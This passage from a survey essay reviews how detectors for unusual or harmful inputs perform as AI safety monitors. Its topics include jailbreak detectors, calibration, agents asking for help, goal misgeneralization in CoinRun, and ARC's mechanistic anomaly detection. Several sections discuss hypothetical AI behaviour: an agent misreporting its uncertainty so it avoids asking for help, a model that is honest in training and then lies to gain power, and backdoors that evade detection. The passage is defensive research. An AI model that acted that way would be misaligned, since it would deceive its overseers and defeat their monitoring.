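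Naming a narrow set of harms makes a low false positive rate easier to achieve. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic would refuse about 500 of the million conversations, including any harmful ones it caught. This helps explain why a company might prefer the narrower system for automatic blocking, though the comparison with MOOD isn't direct, because MOOD's failures are much more varied and often subtle.

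### Thresholds that fail on real users

A detector set to a 1% or 5% false positive rate on one kind of prompt may have a different rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, three other detectors that use a language model's internal signals, and the perplexity detector. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of carefully written instructions, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users. On one set of real prompts, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On another set, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model flagged more than 5%.

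Real prompts are messier than the ones in Dolly and score as more suspicious. This also affects the results for T3, because Dolly was one of its sources of safe prompts for both training and testing. T3's false positive rate could be much higher with real users than in the published tests.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false positives back to about 5%, but recall for a simple classifier trained on Llama-2's internal activations fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. At a nominal 1% false positive rate, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6% recall over the twelve attacks on any language model, even though average AUROCs reached 0.96.

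A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a particular threshold. Suppose every attack gets the same score, which is higher than the scores of 93% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is 0.93, but a threshold that flags only 5% of harmless prompts is above that score, so recall is zero. This nearly happened with SAA on Llama-3, where MTK had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 0.2% of the attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's recall on SAA jumped from 11% to 100% when the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

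Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting recall for each kind of attack at a low, stated false positive rate, and measuring that rate on prompts like those real users write. Their results may overstate how well the detectors work, because they tested published jailbreaks and not attacks designed to evade the detectors.

### What a chat model's confidence is good for

A system could also use a chat model's own probabilities to decide when to abstain, without a separate detector. Plaut and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated...*, tested chat models on multiple-choice questions and found that their confidence didn't match how often they were right. But among models that did well on the questions, wrong answers tended to get lower confidence than right ones.

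A model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help it decide when to abstain. Suppose a model answers half of its questions with a confidence of 0.99 and gets 80% of them right, and answers the other half with a confidence of 0.90 and gets 50% right. It is badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.295. But if it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.95, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 65% to 80%. The designer needs some labeled questions to choose that threshold, and a threshold chosen on one kind of question may not work well on another.

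Confidence is less useful for detecting harm. Feng and colleagues asked general-purpose language models how certain they were that a conversation was acceptable. With Gemma 2 9B, flagging uncertain cases gave an average recall of 10.3%, though adding this score to the guard model's score raised the guard model's average from 38.8% to 41.2%. Plaut and colleagues studied confidence that an answer is correct, but a correct answer to a question about making a poison may be the most harmful one.

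## Unusual inputs, harmful inputs and when an agent should hold back

An OOD detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, but a designer usually wants to know whether the input is dangerous, meaning that the system would probably cause harm by handling it normally. An input can have either property without the other. Here are four messages to a chatbot whose monitor has learned only from English conversations.

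| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A request for a pancake recipe | A question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, from someone who wants to hurt a neighbor |
| Unfamiliar | The same recipe request in Swahili | A request for poison in a newly invented cipher |

An OOD detector may well catch the cipher, but it is also likely to flag the Swahili request, and the question about chemicals contains nothing unusual for it to detect.

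The same distinction applies to agents, which act repeatedly instead of giving a single answer. Many learn by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which some outcomes earn a reward. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can you trust your Agent?* that an unfamiliar situation doesn't necessarily lead such an agent to a harmful decision. If the surroundings change slightly and the agent can still do its task, a safety monitor shouldn't interfere. In the paper's experiments, however, it was difficult to tell harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones.

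### Dangers that look familiar

Some errors are impossible for an OOD detector to catch, however good it is. Suppose dangerous requests follow exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. Any rule that looks only at the request then flags the same share of both, so

recall = false positive rate

A detector that flags 1% of ordinary requests will catch 1% of the dangerous ones. More training data can't raise the share it catches, but information from outside the request might, such as what the user asked for yesterday.

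Faults in the training data have a similar effect. If doctors missed a disease in the records a model learned from, the model may miss it even in the most typical patients. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives another example, in which several agents each behave safely but cause harm together.

Unfamiliarity alone also can't determine when an agent should hold back. Let p be the probability that acting causes harm, H the cost of that harm, and c the cost of asking a person who would prevent it. Asking is worthwhile if

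p × H > c

If the harm would be 1,000 times as bad as having to ask, the agent should ask whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%. If it would be only twice as bad, the agent should ask when the probability is above 50%. An OOD score may help to estimate this probability, but it doesn't measure how bad the harm would be.

### The coffee robot and the vase

Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, nevertheless thinks that agents should detect unfamiliar situations and respond cautiously. The argument goes roughly like this:

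1. Designers presumably wouldn't deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so bad behavior in use probably comes from some difference between the two settings.
2. Training can't cover every situation in a sufficiently general environment, and the world keeps producing situations that didn't exist when the system was trained.
3. In some new situations, the training data don't determine the right action, so the agent can't work it out however well it generalizes.
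4. People can't supervise every action of every agent, and an AI supervisor could fail in unfamiliar situations too.
5. Agents should therefore notice when they are in unfamiliar or uncertain situations, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

A coffee-making robot illustrates the third step. Its work surface held only mugs and ingredients during training, but now there is a vase in the way. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. The designer could add vases to the training data, but the same problem would come up with some other object.

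Plaut acknowledges that the first step has exceptions, because some failures also occur in training and designers miss them or accept them. The second step is hard to dispute. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures inevitably appear only in real use, despite extensive testing.

The third step is convincing for a robot that has seen nothing but coffee. A robot controlled by a large language model has a better chance, since its training text contains plenty of evidence that people dislike broken vases. Plaut notes that a situation can be unfamiliar from a language model's later, specialized training but familiar from the text it first learned from. But the robot can't learn from any amount of text whether this particular vase is an heirloom or something the owner meant to throw away.

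### Objections to relying on the agent

One objection is that there may be too many agents for the available supervisors. Plaut replies that, at least where the stakes are high, people shouldn't deploy agents they can't partly supervise. Companies may deploy them anyway for commercial reasons, so Plaut also studies agents that have to be cautious without help.

Another objection is that the proposal merely renames scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise increasingly capable AI systems. Plaut answers that scalable oversight usually relies on the overseer to find the problem, while here the agent has to alert the overseer to it. This saves a lot of human effort but makes the agent's judgment about when to ask much more important.

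The most serious objection is that a misaligned agent (one with goals its designer didn't intend) may misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but says the method is for training an agent to be aligned, not for catching a misaligned one after deployment. It aims to make the agent uncertain about its own objective, so that it has a reason to ask.

This reply is reasonable, but it is a large concession. An agent that is already certain of the wrong goal has no reason to ask, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

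### CoinRun

Training on CoinRun, a simple video game, produces agents of this kind. The player starts on the left, jumps over gaps and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. According to Plaut, the trained agent collects it about 95% of the time. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often jumps over it and runs to the wall.

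The agent still plays well but pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying problem "goal-environment ambiguity", in which two goals lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. "Get the coin" and "get to the wall" earned the same rewards, so the agent couldn't tell from the training data which goal its designers meant.

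In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such an agent would ask for help when it needed it. They trained one agent on the ordinary game and a second, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin placed at random. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action, and then the first agent took over again.

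The researchers first tried five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action, including its highest action probability and the entropy of its action probabilities. They used the ordinary game to set a threshold for each measure. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than it had been on 80% of the ordinary steps.

All five measures did better than never asking, with no significant difference between them. But a threshold that would trigger on 20% of the steps in the ordinary game also triggered on about 20% in the changed one, so moving the coin hardly affected how often the agent seemed uncertain. The agent usually asked at the wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it passed it.

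Next, they tried Deep SVDD, an OOD detector that learns to place normal observations close to a single point and flags any that land far from it. With the raw image, it did only slightly better than the uncertainty measures, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal features, but only about as well as asking at random on a fixed share of steps, which clearly beat all five uncertainty measures.

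### Why the detectors missed the coin

To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the changed levels to decide when the expert should act. A designer couldn't do this in practice without having the changed levels in advance. Both helpers did far better than every other method. The table shows how often each called on the expert.

| What the helper could see | Steps with the coin in view | Steps without the coin in view |
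|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper had learned to ask when the coin appeared. The second seemed to ignore the coin and asked near ledges, where a coin often happened to be. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. During training, the agent could earn every reward by running to the wall, so it didn't need to recognize coins.

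A detector that relies on those features therefore can't detect that the coin has moved. One that uses the raw image has the necessary information, but nothing in the ordinary levels shows that a few yellow pixels matter more than a new background.

### Asking after a while without success

In a 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin, Plaut and others, once the agent asked for help, the expert kept control for the rest of the level. Plaut reports that the elaborate detectors, including Deep SVDD and an ensemble, did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Average scores in the comparison ranged from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even an agent that runs for the wall must often pick up the coin.

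One of the two best methods was to ask when the agent's highest action probability was low. The other was to ask with a fixed probability q on every step, the same rule that had served as the random baseline in 2024. This rule doesn't look at the game at all, but it makes help more likely the longer a level lasts:

P(the agent has asked by step t) = 1 − (1 − q)^t

With q at 1%, an agent that gets the coin after 50 steps has a 39% chance of having asked for help, while one that misses the coin and is still at the wall after 500 steps has a 99% chance. The agent therefore gets more help on the levels where it is failing, even though the rule contains no description of the failure. Plaut compares this to a person who asks for help after working on a problem for a while without solving it.

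The rule works only because running to the wall does no harm, so the expert can still go back for the coin. If the wall killed the player, help would usually come too late. Plaut suggests changing the game in this way for future tests.

Some robot monitors already treat these two kinds of failure separately. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which has one detector for erratic movements and another for robots that move steadily but make no progress. The first has to react quickly because the robot might knock something over. The second needs a longer observation period because a few seconds of steady movement don't show whether the robot is making progress.

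### Would more varied training have been enough?

Results from CoinRun also suggest that designers don't need complete coverage. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins placed at random in the last fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise found that the agent was less likely to run past the coin when more of its training levels had randomly placed coins.

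These are large improvements from modest variety, but the designers knew they had to vary the coin's position. Someone who hadn't thought of that might have added new backgrounds and enemies instead, and the agent could still have learned to run to the wall.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduces how much the designer has to get right. In its maze game, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "find the cheese" almost always lead to the same place. In one experiment, the cheese in the rare exceptions was still within a small region around that corner. A mouse trained on this mixture in the ordinary way did badly when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. Other methods chose training levels by how far the mouse fell short of the best possible score. They presented the exceptions more often, and in some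 cases the mouse learned to look for the cheese. The designer still had to include a few levels in which the two goals differ.

### A guarantee for agents that ask

An agent in a game can learn from its mistakes, but a surgical robot may be unable to undo them. Plaut illustrates the problem with an agent that has two buttons. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can't reverse its choice. If it can learn only by pressing a button, it can't be sure of choosing the right one.

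Plaut, Juan Liévano-Karim, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell proved that a mentor can solve this problem. When the agent asks for help, the mentor demonstrates what to do in the current situation. Let R(T) be the agent's regret after T steps, meaning the gap between the mentor's expected reward and its own, and let Q(T) be the number of times it has asked. Their algorithm guarantees that

R(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0 as T grows

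So the agent eventually does almost as well as the mentor on average, and asks for help on a smaller and smaller share of steps. For instance, if Q(T) were the square root of T, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million. The theorem holds even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent can never start over.

The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method and asks when the current situation is too unlike earlier ones. The designer doesn't have to list any dangers, but the proof needs several assumptions:

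- A mentor is available whenever the agent asks.
- What the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, and less reliably as they become less similar. Plaut calls this local generalization.
- The agent can calculate exactly how similar two situations are.
- The set of possible policies isn't too complicated, in a sense related to the VC dimension.

Plaut calls calculating similarity exactly unrealistic. Local generalization also depends on how the agent describes a situation. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two as similar. In CoinRun, a more extreme case, a level with the coin in the middle may look almost the same as one without it when measured by the agent's own features, although the right action is different.

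A second theorem, by Sarah Liaw and Plaut, replaces the mentor with a safe fallback action that always earns 0. The agent knows how far each situation is from its training data. It also knows that its usual policy earns a positive reward at distance zero and that this reward can change only gradually with distance. Suppose the reward is 1 at distance zero and can fall by at most 0.5 per unit. The agent can then safely use its usual policy up to 2 units away. At 4 units, it risks a loss of at most 1, which may be worth accepting once to learn how well the policy works there.

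The algorithm explores nearby situations in this way and always abstains on very distant ones. Its average regret, measured here against the best possible policy, also approaches zero. However, the proof assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, which is rarely true of an agent whose actions affect what happens next.

### Letting language-model agents quit

Many language-model agents have no expert to ask, but they can stop. Plaut describes an experiment led by Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri that used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

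The researchers ran 12 language models on every task with three prompts. The first was ToolEmu's standard prompt. The second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences, or if it didn't know enough about its instructions, its situation or the effects of its actions. The table gives the average changes from the standard prompt.

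| Prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Instructions on when to quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained 0.64 in safety on average, much more than the open-weight Llama and Qwen models, but some of them also lost more helpfulness.

The detailed prompt describes kinds of ignorance, at least some of which the agents seem to have recognized, without naming any specific danger. That is good evidence for Plaut's general approach, and adding a few sentences to a prompt takes almost no effort. But the prompt also reminds the agent to be careful, and the experiment didn't test a prompt that did this without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may account for only part of the gain. The experiment also used only one benchmark, with simulated tools. In real use, quitting halfway can itself do damage, for instance if an agent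 has deleted old files but hasn't yet saved the new ones.

### Did the model answer for its usual reasons?

The methods so far look for unusual situations or for signs that an agent is uncertain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment, proposed in 2022 to look for unusual reasons instead. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its answers may not reveal it.)

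A model predicts what the vault's security cameras will show. The designer wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the cameras could show a diamond because a thief has replaced it with a fake or tampered with them. ARC's plan has three steps:

1. Collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal calculations, of why it predicts a diamond on camera in these cases. For example, the model may represent a stable object that reflects light into the cameras.
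3. In a new case where the model predicts a diamond on camera, check whether the same explanation still applies, and flag the case if it doesn't.

An ordinary OOD detector checks whether an input is unusual, while this method checks whether the model processes it in an unusual way. ARC notes that a model can process an outlier normally and an innocuous input abnormally. So in principle, the method could avoid flagging a harmless Swahili request but flag a dangerous answer to an ordinary question, if the model produced that answer for a new reason.

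ARC's more ambitious hope is to detect when a model that answered honestly in training only because it wanted to survive starts giving false answers to gain power. In training, its answers would vary with its beliefs about the question, while its decision to be honest stayed fixed. Later, its answers would vary with its strategy. A detector might flag this difference the first time the model decided to lie, even if nobody had anticipated the lie.

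The plan depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC said it didn't yet have, and on a way to find explanations for large models, which it said might be impossible. ARC suggested backdoors as a simpler test, in which the detector has to recognize inputs that activate a model's hidden flaw. It would be more impressed if the detector succeeded when its designer had to commit to it before the attacker chose the backdoor.

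### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

Researchers can test a rougher version of the idea without a full theory of explanation, by checking whether a model's internal activations look unusual. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, did this with language models it had trained to be "quirky". The models were supposed to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice, and to use a particular unreliable shortcut, which was sometimes right, when it mentioned Bob. The detector learned from Alice's easy questions and then had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions.

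The detectors first achieved an excellent average AUROC of 0.95, but they could have done so just by detecting the name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names to prompt Alice's behavior and 16 to prompt Bob's, and tested the detectors on unseen names. This usually made detection harder.

They tested many detectors on two fairly small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROCs for four of the ten question types in their results.

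| Questions about | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors worked very well on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every model and task. Changing the method often made little difference, because the activation-based scores tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Llama hadn't properly learned Bob's behavior on some tasks, which would explain why a detector missed it there, but it had learned the behavior for city populations and sentiment.

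Detectors that could also use the unlabeled test questions did better. The best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 for the best detectors that could not. An unlabeled sample of the new inputs also helps in the theorems on abstention.

Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. Bob's shortcuts are simple and artificial, and a deceptive model might leave different traces.

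### Harmless anomalies

On questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the best detector for Mistral still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.93, almost as high as the 0.96 on questions where they would disagree. The detector succeeded at detecting an unusual way of answering, but Bob's answers to the first kind of question are correct, so a system that blocked every anomaly would also block many good answers.

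The diamond example has the same problem. Suppose a thief arrives with a new kind of drill, and the AI system that guards the vault responds by locking a door that it never had to use in training. The diamond stays on camera because it is still in the vault, but part of the explanation is new, so a strict test would raise a false alarm. The designer could relax the test to allow for new ways of protecting the diamond, but it isn't clear how to do that without also allowing some new ways of fooling the cameras.

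A deceptive model raises the opposite worry. If it always does whatever best serves its long-term plans, then it was honest in training and lies later for the same reason. Whether the lie counts as an anomaly depends on how detailed the explanation of its behavior in training is. An explanation that includes the model's decision to be honest would no longer apply when it lies, but "the model does what serves its plans" would still apply.

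A flag can still be useful if a person can investigate it. ARC suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, but concedes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can tell what the right answer was.
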